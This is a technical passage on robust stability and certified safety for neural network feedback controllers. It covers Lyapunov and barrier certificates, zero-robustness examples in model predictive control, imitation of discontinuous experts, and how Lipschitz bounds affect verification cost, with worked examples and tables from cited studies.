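Robust safety also requires the state to stay out of the unsafe region under disturbances. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) considers the set of states that the closed loop can reach from a starting set under disturbances up to size δ, and constructs a barrier function from a Lyapunov function for this reachable set. With the clipped controller at k = 4, starting states within 0.1 of the origin and disturbances up to 0.1, the reachable set is the interval from −0.6 to 0.6. A robust barrier function can therefore certify that the state stays out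 of an unsafe region beyond 0.8, even though the target is unstable.

### Robustness and continuous certificates

In discrete time, convergence is robust exactly when a smooth Lyapunov function exists. Kellett and Teel (2005) prove this in *On the robustness of KL-stability for difference inclusions* for systems that may have several possible next states. *Robust* means that the system still converges under small errors in the measured state and small disturbances to the next state. The permitted size of these errors and disturbances may vary from state to state, but it must be positive everywhere except at the target.

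Three results matter for learned controllers, each with its own assumptions:

- Suppose that every state has a closed, bounded and nonempty set of possible next states, and that this set varies upper semicontinuously. For an ordinary controller, this means that the closed loop g is continuous. Then asymptotic stability is robust if and only if a smooth V exists with V(x⁺) ≤ V(x)/e.
- If g is also continuous in the stronger sense for several next states, which is automatic for an ordinary controller, asymptotic stability is always robust.
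- If g has no continuity at all, a continuous V with this decrease is still enough to make stability robust.

ReLU and tanh networks are continuous, so if one stabilises a continuous discrete-time plant, a smooth Lyapunov function exists on the region of attraction. *A Smooth Lyapunov Function from a Class-KL Estimate* (Teel and Praly, 2000) proves the corresponding continuous-time result for locally Lipschitz dynamics. The closed loop meets this condition when the plant does, because these networks are also locally Lipschitz.

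The last of the three results is surprising because it holds even if the controller is discontinuous. This is possible because, away from the target, V falls by at least some fixed amount at each step. If V is continuous, a small enough error in the next state changes V by less than half that amount, so V still falls. *Further Input-to-State Stability Subtleties for Discrete-Time Systems* (Lazar, Heemels and Teel, 2013) shows that a continuous Lyapunov function gives this tolerance on closed and bounded sets, for errors both before and after the step.

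None of these theorems guarantees a large tolerance. For the clipped controller, suppose that a disturbance of size up to δ changes the state after each step. For slopes of 2 or more, the interval [−r, r] remains invariant if

1 − 2/k + δ ≤ r ≤ 1 − δ,

so some interval survives only if δ ≤ 1/k. A slope of 2 tolerates disturbances up to 0.5, a slope of 4 up to 0.25, and a slope of 1,000 only up to 0.001. For slopes between 1 and 2 the limit is 1 − 1/k, so a slope of 2 is best.

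As k grows without limit, the controller becomes a switch that applies −1 to positive states and 1 to negative ones. The interval from −1 to 1 is still invariant, but it has no margin for disturbances. A state just above zero moves to just above −1, where an arbitrarily small push can send it out of the interval, and it then diverges. The largest invariant set is the same at every slope from 1 upwards, but the disturbance it can tolerate first grows and then falls to zero.

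### A stable controller with no robustness

Predictive controllers designed to converge can behave in the same way. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) presents closed loops that are asymptotically stable, although arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state far from the target. The disturbed state stays well inside the set where the optimisation problem has a solution, so the controller always has a feasible plan but makes no progress towards the target.

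Their examples have either state constraints or a short planning horizon with a *terminal constraint*, which restricts where each plan may end. For this to happen, the optimal cost and the controller must both be discontinuous somewhere inside the feasible set. It does not happen for linear plants with convex constraints.

A plant with two state variables shows how a short horizon can cause it. Take

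x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u),
x₂⁺ = |x|u, with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1,

where |x| is the distance from the origin. The controller plans two steps, minimises the sum of squared distances, and requires every plan to end exactly at the origin. If x₁ is not zero, the only feasible plan is u = 1 followed by u = 0. If x₁ is zero, the best plan starts with u = 0. The state therefore moves to (0, |x|) and then to the origin, so every trajectory arrives within two steps.

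Suppose a disturbance adds a tiny ε to x₁ after every step. The state (0, 1) becomes (ε, 1). Since x₁ is no longer zero, the controller applies u = 1 again, and the state returns to the vertical axis at a distance of √(1 + ε²) from the origin. This repeats at every later step, so the state never gets closer than 1 to the origin, however small ε is.

The optimal cost is 2|x|² where x₁ ≠ 0 and |x|² where x₁ = 0. It decreases at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function, but it is discontinuous at x₁ = 0. The loop has no continuous Lyapunov function, because Kellett and Teel's theorem would then make the loop robust, which it is not.

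For a discontinuous closed loop, a verifier must prove that V decreases by at least some positive minimum amount at states away from the target. The continuous function |x|² + x₁² also decreases at every state except the origin, but from (ε, 1) it decreases by only ε². Since ε can be arbitrarily small, an arbitrarily small disturbance can cancel this decrease even though the state is far from the target.

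In *On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations*, Kellett and Teel (2002) *regularise* such loops. At a jump, the regularised loop may also move to any limit of the next states from nearby points. Here, the state (0, 1) may then move to the origin or stay where it is. Because it can stay there for ever, the regularised loop is not stable. This shows, without simulating disturbances, that the original loop is not robust.

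### A discontinuous controller can still be robust

The failure in the example comes from the planning problem rather than the plant, because a different controller works on the same plant. This controller picks the input that gives the lowest next value of V(x) = 2|x₁| + |x₂|, which means u = 0 if |x| > 2|x₁| and u = 1 otherwise. It is also discontinuous, but V is continuous and falls by at least 46 per cent at every step. A disturbance of size d raises V by at most √5 × d, so the state eventually stays within about 5d of the target.

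A longer horizon also removes the problem at (ε, 1). With three steps, the predictive controller can start with u = 0 and move to (ε, 0), which gives a much lower objective value than staying at a distance of 1.

Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, prove robustness for a broad class of predictive controllers whose cost and control law may both be discontinuous. They assume that:

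- the plant and the cost of a given plan are continuous;
- the permitted inputs form a closed and bounded set;
- the optimisation problem penalises violations of state limits instead of forbidding them;
- plans end in a sublevel set of the terminal cost, with the target in its interior;
- a known controller keeps the state in this terminal set and reduces the terminal cost by at least the cost of each step.

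The proof uses the plan left over from the previous step. The terminal controller moves states on the edge of the terminal set into its interior, so the leftover plan remains feasible after a small disturbance. Its cost changes only slightly, even if the optimal plan changes completely. This argument doesn't apply to the two-step example because its terminal set is a single point. If a disturbance moves the state to (ε, 1), the leftover input u = 0 takes it to (ε, 0) instead of to the origin.

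Rawlings's lecture notes, *Nonlinear model predictive control* (2025), present the same conclusion and extend it to actuators that can only switch between fixed settings. A jump in the expert's decisions is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the expert is fragile.

### What a network learns from a discontinuous expert

A continuous network cannot reproduce a jump in the expert's control input. If the jump has size J, the network's error is at least J/2 at points arbitrarily close to the jump, however large the network is. The error-bound proof for imitation then works only if the expert tolerates an input error of that size. Whether this error harms the closed loop depends on how the plant responds to inputs between the expert's values on either side of the jump.

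For the robust controller above, intermediate inputs are harmless. The next value of V is (1 − u) × 2|x₁| + u|x|. The controller jumps where 2|x₁| = |x|, and there every input u between 0 and 1 gives the same next value of V. A network that blends the two decisions near this boundary therefore changes that value only slightly.

The fragile two-step expert is harder to copy because randomly drawn training states almost never have x₁ = 0. The recorded decision is therefore u = 1 every time, and a network can fit the data perfectly by always outputting 1. This network has a Lipschitz constant of zero and every disc around the origin is invariant, but the state never gets closer to the target.

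If the data also include the expert's second steps, the network might learn u = |x₁|/w near the axis, capped at 1, for some small w. This controller is continuous and the state converges from every starting point, so stability is robust and a smooth certificate exists. But a disturbance of size w in x₁ after every step still traps the state. Copying the expert more closely means a smaller w, which increases the network's slope of 1/w and allows smaller disturbances to trap the state.

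In obstacle avoidance, the average of two good decisions can be bad. Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle of half-width 0.5 with a sideways offset y from its centre line, and one decision moves the vehicle sideways by u, with |u| ≤ 1. An expert that steers fully left or fully right always clears the obstacle. A network that outputs u = ky, clipped to this range, ends at an offset of (1 + k)y when y is small, so it crashes if |y| < 0.5/(1 + k). This unsafe strip extends 0.05 to either side of the centre line when the slope k is 9, and 0.005 when it is 99. A steeper slope enlarges the true safe region, but no continuous network that steers left on one side and right on the other can remove the strip.

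Frequent decisions can make the expert itself fragile. If it decides n times during the approach and each decision moves the vehicle by 1/n, a sensor error just above 1/n can reverse every decision and hold the vehicle near the centre line. In *Hybrid MPC*, Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues find that for obstacle avoidance, and for targets made of separate points, the measurement noise that can be tolerated necessarily shrinks to zero as the sampling period does. Kellett describes a similar problem for a tricycle that must reach a given position and, from some configurations, has to choose between turning left and right. Holding each decision for a fixed time helps, because the tricycle then moves away from the configuration where a small error could reverse the choice.

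The imitation proofs of Schwan and colleagues avoid these difficulties because their plants are linear with convex constraints, their experts are continuous, and their convergence theorem assumes a continuous network with zero output at the target. Even for linear plants, though, training data can contain jumps if it comes from a predictive controller whose solver stops before it reaches the optimum. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright note in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC* that such a controller need not be continuous, but they still prove robust stability under additional conditions. With hard state constraints, for example, a small change in the state must require only a small change in the plan to keep it feasible, which holds for linear plants whose constraints are linear inequalities.

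## Do lower Lipschitz constants make invariant sets easier to find?

A lower Lipschitz constant lets a verifier use larger cells, so a proof needs fewer of them. This advantage has a limit for controllers, because one that is barely steep enough to stabilise the plant leaves almost no margin for verifier error, and the proof then takes more computation again. Two sweeps from 2026 measured the effect of the certificate's constant, but the evidence about the controller's constant is less direct.

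### Why a steeper function needs smaller cells

*Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2024) describes how to check that a function F is negative throughout a region by testing it only at grid points. If F has Lipschitz constant L and every state in the region lies within a distance τ of a grid point, then F at any state is at most Lτ above its value at the nearest grid point. So if F is below −Lτ at every grid point, it is negative throughout the region. If L doubles, τ has to halve to keep the same margin, which takes 4 times as many grid points in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

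The clipped controller from the previous section is u = −kx, limited to the range from −1 to 1, and the plant is x⁺ = 2x + u. When the slope k is above 3, the target is unstable, but the interval of states from −1 to 1 is still invariant.

Suppose a verifier bounds the plant and the controller separately. On a cell of width w where the controller is not clipped, the term 2x varies by 2w and the controller's output by kw. The two changes partly cancel, so the next state (2 − k)x varies by (k − 2)w. Separate bounds do not account for the cancellation and give (k + 2)w, which is 4w too wide, or 2w at each end.

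If the proof allows for this error on every cell, it acts like a disturbance of size 2w. As the previous section showed, some interval [−r, r] stays invariant only if the disturbance is at most 1/k, so w can be at most 1/(2k). At that limit only the interval with r = 1 − 1/k passes the check, and the number of equal cells is

2r/w = 2(1 − 1/k) × 2k = 4(k − 1).

This gives 12 cells for a slope of 4 and 76 for a slope of 20. The steeper controller needs about six times as many cells, although its true safe region is no smaller.

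The number of cells also depends on the verifier. Where the actuator limit clips the controller, its output is constant and the excess disappears. A verifier that recomputes the bounds for each cell can use this to prove the whole interval from −1 to 1 invariant with only four cells, for any slope of 2 or more. On the cell from 0 to 0.5, the term 2x lies between 0 and 1 and the input between −1 and 0, so the next state lies between −1 and 1. On the cell from 0.5 to 1, the input is −1 and the next state lies between 0 and 1. The other two cells are mirror images.

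A verifier that uses only Lipschitz constants does much worse. It computes the next state at the centre of each cell and allows an error of (k + 2)h on either side, where h is half the cell's width. The interval has to contain the largest overshoot, 1 − 2/k, plus this error, so 1 − 2/k + (k + 2)h ≤ r. The outermost centre, r − h, moves to 2(r − h) − 1, and adding the same error gives the condition r ≤ 1 − kh. Both conditions can hold if h ≤ 1/(k(k + 1)), so k² cells are enough, which is 16 for a slope of 4 and 400 for a slope of 20.

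Below a slope of 2, the same calculation gives 2k/(k − 1) cells. The count rises again as the slope falls because a slow closed loop tolerates little verifier error. The table also lists the control cost, which is the sum of x² + u² over all future steps, for a starting point close enough to the target that clipping has no effect.

| Slope k | Cost, as a multiple of x² | Cells with Lipschitz constants only |
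|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 4 | No convergence | 16 |
| 20 | No convergence | 400 |

The slope that is easiest to verify, 2, is close to the slope that performs best, 1.618. Reducing a controller's slope from 20 to 2 would therefore help both verification and performance, but reducing it further to 1.1 would harm both.

### Cell counts in several dimensions

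Wei and colleagues prove worst-case limits for a verifier that keeps splitting a box Q until it has established the sign of a function Φ to within a tolerance δ. If the verifier uses only a bound K on the Lipschitz constant of Φ, the number of cells is at most of the order of

(√n × c × K / (2δ))ⁿ × vol(Q).

Here n is the number of state variables, vol(Q) is the volume of the box, and c is the larger of 2 and the ratio of the box's longest side to its shortest. The formula assumes that no early result stops the search and that the check covers the whole box.

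The verifier can also compute the gradient of Φ at the centre of each cell. It then knows how Φ slopes there and has to allow only for the curvature. If H is a bound on the second derivative, measured as the largest curvature in any direction, the number of cells is at most of the order of

(n × c² × H / (4δ))^(n/2) × vol(Q).

The exponent is half as large because the error now shrinks with the square of the cell's width. For a unit cube in four dimensions, with K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001, the first formula gives 16 trillion cells and the second 16 million.

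The Lipschitz constant still matters in the second formula because it limits H. In the networks that Wei and colleagues use, the bound on H grows as the Lipschitz bound to the power 1.5. In four dimensions, doubling a certificate's Lipschitz bound therefore multiplies the worst-case count for checking that the certificate is positive by 16 with the first formula and by 8 with the second.

### Varying the certificate's constant

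Wei and colleagues tested how much of this growth occurs in practice. They trained certificates with different upper limits on the Lipschitz constant, using four random seeds for each limit, and timed the proof that the Lyapunov function decreases. The times below are means, measured on a graphics processor.

| Plant (state variables) | Lipschitz bounds of the certificate | Time to prove the decrease |
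|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 1, 2, 4 | 0.72, 0.73, 0.71 s |
| Path following (2) | 1, 2, 4 | 1.92, 1.91, 1.92 s |
| Third-order system (3) | 2.5, 5, 10 | 1.26, 1.29, 1.21 s |
| Cart with a pole (4) | 1, 2, 4 | 11.1, 14.7, 17.6 s |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 0.5, 1 | 293, 506 s |
| Robot arm (8) | 0.5, 1 | 5.1, 9.5 h |

With two or three state variables, the Lipschitz bound made no visible difference. Quadrupling the bound on the cart multiplied the time by 1.6. Doubling it multiplied the time by 1.7 on the quadrotor and 1.9 on the robot arm. These increases are far below the worst case, in which doubling the bound would multiply the number of cells by 64 with six state variables and by 256 with eight.

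All 64 training runs produced a certificate that passed the checks, so the sweep gives no evidence that a lower constant raises the success rate. The sweep also doesn't report certified volumes for the different bounds, so a faster proof may have covered a smaller region.

Part of the saving may also come only from rescaling V. Dividing a Lyapunov function V by 10 gives another Lyapunov function whose Lipschitz constant K is ten times lower. Its decrease at each step is also ten times smaller, so the proof needs a tolerance δ ten times finer, and K/δ does not change. Wei and colleagues warn that at a fixed tolerance, the apparent speed-up only reflects lower relative precision. A very flat certificate also has tiny gradients, which makes it harder to train.

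Ledesma Martin and Pauli measured the certified area at different upper bounds on how much the network G inside a PLNet certificate can magnify distances. They raised this bound from 1 to 16 and kept the lower bound at 0.5, with one random seed and no time limit.

| Upper bound on G | Pendulum, original box | Pendulum, with rings | Path tracking, original box | Path tracking, with rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
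| 1 | 261.8 | 1,511 | 15.3 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 147.2 | 558 | 10.9 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 97.3 | 494 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 84.4 | 464 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| 16 | 63.6 | 232 | 10.4 | 18.8 |

On the pendulum, the certified area fell with each increase in the Lipschitz bound ν, from 1,511 to 232 after the ring expansion. Every certificate passed the verifier on the original box, so the decline comes from the shape of the sublevel sets. V lies between 0.125‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². The box has a half-width of 12, so V is at least 0.125 × 144 = 18 outside it. V is below 18 at every state closer to the target than 6/ν, so the certified set must contain a disc of that radius. The disc's area is 113 for ν = 1 but only 0.44 for ν = 16. The actual sets are larger, but a high bound allows training to produce a long, thin set that reaches the edge of the box while its area is still small.

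One seed is not enough to establish the size of the effect. The differences between 558, 494 and 464 are well within the variation across the five seeds of the earlier experiment, which used an upper bound of 2. The 1,511 is more likely to reflect a real gain because it is far above 1,040, the best of those five runs.

Path tracking shows no clear trend. The area falls until the upper bound reaches 4 and then rises, and all five values lie within about 1.4 standard deviations of the earlier mean of 24.2.

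A tight bound can also make training harder. The pendulum certificate with a bound of 1 needed three rounds of training and verification, while the others needed one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli caution that an overly tight bound may leave the network too inflexible to train or verify.

### Varying the controller's constant

Both sweeps varied the certificate's Lipschitz constant. This can be done without changing the controller, although both studies retrained the controller each time. Lowering the controller's own Lipschitz constant changes the closed-loop system and therefore its true safe region.

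Several methods limit a controller's Lipschitz constant. *Spectral normalisation* divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Each layer then has a constant of at most 1, and a fixed scaling factor sets the constant of the whole network. In reinforcement learning, the objective can include a penalty on steepness. *Distillation* trains a new, smoother network to imitate an existing controller.

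Wei and colleagues combine the first and last of these ideas. Their controllers are networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound, and training begins by imitating an LQR. Their verifier kept its speed advantage when they repeated the timing tests with spectral normalisation and another way of enforcing the bound. But they did not vary the bound itself. They set it at or slightly above the steepness of the LQR so that the network could reproduce the LQR's gains, which gave bounds of 38 for the pendulum, 84 for the cart and 3 for path following.

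Their formulas indicate what a lower bound could save. The Lipschitz bound for the decrease condition contains the term

(certificate's bound) × (A + B × controller's bound),

where A limits how strongly the plant's motion depends on its state, and B how strongly it depends on the input. For the pendulum, A is 9.81 and B is 1, so the controller contributes 38 of the 47.8 in the second bracket. A bound of 12 would reduce the bracket to 21.8. The saving in the whole condition would be smaller, because a further term depends on the curvature of the certificate and not on the controller's slope.

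However, the controller's Lipschitz bound cannot fall below 9.81. Near the upright position, gravity's torque grows by 9.81 N m per radian of tilt, and a controller that reacts less strongly cannot hold the pendulum up. Just above that limit, the pendulum would settle very slowly, which makes the proof harder. Sweeping the bound from about 10 to 38 would show where this difficulty offsets the benefit of a lower bound.

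Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, come closer to testing the controller's constant. Their plants have random disturbances, and the aim is to prove that the state reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe region, with at least a chosen probability. This is a different guarantee from invariance, but the check works in the same way. At the centre of every cell, the expected next value of the certificate V must be lower than the smallest value of V in the cell by more than τK, where τ is the size of the cell and

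K = L_V × L_f × (L_π + 1).

The three constants belong to the certificate, the plant and the controller. If L_π is large, halving it nearly halves the required margin.

Badings and colleagues trained one group of controllers with PPO and penalised high Lipschitz constants. They trained a second group with four other reinforcement-learning algorithms and no penalty. In both groups, a second stage of training adjusted the controller and the certificate together until the verifier accepted them. Each configuration had ten runs of up to 30 minutes and counted as a failure if three or more ran out of time. All the controllers below had 100,000 steps of initial training, and the required probability was 99.9999 per cent.

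| Plant | With penalty (PPO) | Without penalty (four algorithms, two settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 42 s | 66 to 185 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 175 s | 163 to 256 s |
| Pendulum | 137 s | 193 to 708 s, with one failure |

The penalised controllers were faster on the first and last plants, but two unpenalised configurations were slightly faster on the harder layout. On a fourth plant, with collision avoidance, the penalised controllers took 137 seconds and the fastest unpenalised ones took 95.

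This comparison cannot isolate the effect of steepness because the two groups used different learning algorithms and the second stage changed every controller before the final proof. The settings of that second stage also had a large effect, since five of the twelve combinations of algorithm and training length failed on the pendulum with one setting and none failed with the other. More initial training tended to lengthen verification slightly, which Badings and colleagues suggest may be a sign of over-training for reward.

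A controlled test would train the same controller with several Lipschitz bounds, then keep each trained controller fixed while searching for a certificate. It would have to record the sampled region as well as the certified one, since a smoother controller's higher volume ratio is no improvement if it comes only from a smaller true region. Recording the control cost would show whether the smoother controller has become too weak.

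A low Lipschitz constant is not enough for some proofs. Sharma and colleagues verify a condition that contains the controller's slope, so the required grid spacing also depends on how fast that slope changes with the state. The slope of a clipped linear controller jumps from −k to 0 where clipping begins. No finite constant bounds the slope's rate of change there, however small k is, so the method needs smooth controllers, such as the tanh networks in the study. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting conditions could be very conservative, and they report how often the conditions fail at sampled points in their experiments.

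### Tighter estimates for the same controller

A verifier rarely works with a network's exact Lipschitz constant, which is intractable to compute in general. The usual substitute multiplies the constants of the layers, and the product can be far too high. Badings and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(4x − y), b = ReLU(y − x), output = ReLU(a + 2b).

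A change of 1 in x can change a by 4 and b by 1, a total of 5. The output layer multiplies a change in b by 2, so the product of the two layers' Lipschitz constants is 10. This overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant because it combines the large input weight of a with the large output weight of b. The output changes at a rate of at most 4, which occurs when only a is active.

Their method gives each neuron a weight that reflects its influence on the output, which lowers the estimate from 10 to 6. It also treats a ReLU as the average of two functions, z and |z|. Because z is linear, the method can multiply the weight matrices for that part before bounding them, which lets opposite signs cancel. With both improvements, the estimate is 4, which is exact.

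For the clipped controller with slope k, adding the separate Lipschitz constants of the system and the controller gives a bound of k + 2 for the closed loop, but the exact constant is k − 2 when k is at least 4. Repeating the earlier calculation with the exact constant gives (k − 2)² cells instead of k². The count falls from 16 to 4 at a slope of 4, and from 400 to 324 at a slope of 20.

On the linear system with the harder layout, the tighter estimates reduced the mean time for a 99 per cent guarantee from 668 seconds to 110. At 99.9 per cent, the version with them took 127 seconds, while the version without them failed. The estimates also enter the training objective and so influence the final networks, which means the verifier alone does not account for these gains. Each estimate takes 0.2 seconds to compute. LipBaB, a program that can compute exact constants for ReLU networks, took 0.5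 seconds to produce a first estimate, which was 40 per cent higher on average, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. For the clipped controller at a slope of 20, overestimating the controller's constant by 40 per cent would raise the number of cells from 400 to 552.

Badings and colleagues also reduce the certificate's Lipschitz constant by taking the certificate's logarithm. For a guarantee of 99.9999 per cent, the original certificate has to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe region, while its logarithm has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. This makes verification easier, whereas dividing the certificate by a constant does not. The logarithm compresses high values more than low ones, so the verifier no longer has to use the steepness at the highest values as its bound everywhere. In one worked example, the cells can be more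 than 60 times as wide in each dimension. For a planar robot with three state variables, only the combination of logarithms and tighter estimates succeeded, even when the required probability was just 80 per cent.

Curvature bounds can also make verification easier without changing the controller. On identical pendulum networks, Wei and colleagues' verifier proved the decrease condition in 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, while dReal took about 990 seconds in two of four runs and more than an hour in the other two. Computing gradients and second derivatives makes each cell slower to check, but the verifier needs so many fewer cells that the total time falls.

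### Interval bounds and contraction

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) avoids Lipschitz constants. It proves *contraction*, meaning that neighbouring trajectories approach each other exponentially under a measure of distance that may vary from state to state. To do this, it computes an interval for each entry of a state-dependent matrix over a whole cell, then proves the contraction condition for every matrix within those intervals. A steep controller still widens the intervals, but only in the cells where it is steep.

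A matrix for ten state variables has 100 entries, so testing every combination of upper and lower limits would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks. A theorem about interval matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, without losing precision.

The order of the calculation also matters, for the same reason as in the clipped example. If a variable appears several times in a formula, interval arithmetic treats each appearance as independent. In one dimension, the condition requires that

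2ΘD + 2Θ²J + 2cΘ² ≤ 0,

where Θ describes the distance measure, D its rate of change, J the slope of the closed loop and c the rate of contraction. Suppose that Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, D between −2 and −1.5 and J between −1 and 1, and that c is 0.5. Bounding the terms one by one gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, so the proof fails. The same expression written as 2Θ(D + Θ(J + c)) has a range from −5 to 0, and the proof succeeds.

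Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller and a distance measure for a quadrotor with ten state variables. The certified region extends 10 metres from the centre in each direction and allows tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. The verifier divided it into only 100 cells by splitting the ranges of the two tilt angles, whereas a grid with ten points per axis would have ten billion points. Training and certification together took 644 seconds.

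The result is a contraction region, not an invariant set. Some simulated trajectories left the region, although they later returned and settled on the planned path. The convergence guarantee applies only if the trajectories, and the shortest paths between them, stay inside the region.

The paper includes a simple rule for finding starting states from which the system provably stays in the region. From hovering at the centre, the nearest edge of the region is the tilt limit, 0.39 radians away. In this experiment, the method's squared distance can differ from the ordinary squared distance by a factor of up to 50, so the rule covers starting states within 0.39/√50 = 0.056 of hovering, in units that mix metres, radians and speeds. Larger invariant sets may exist, but finding them would require further calculation. The guarantee also assumes that the actuators can deliver any input the controller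 requests, because the method does not enforce input limits.
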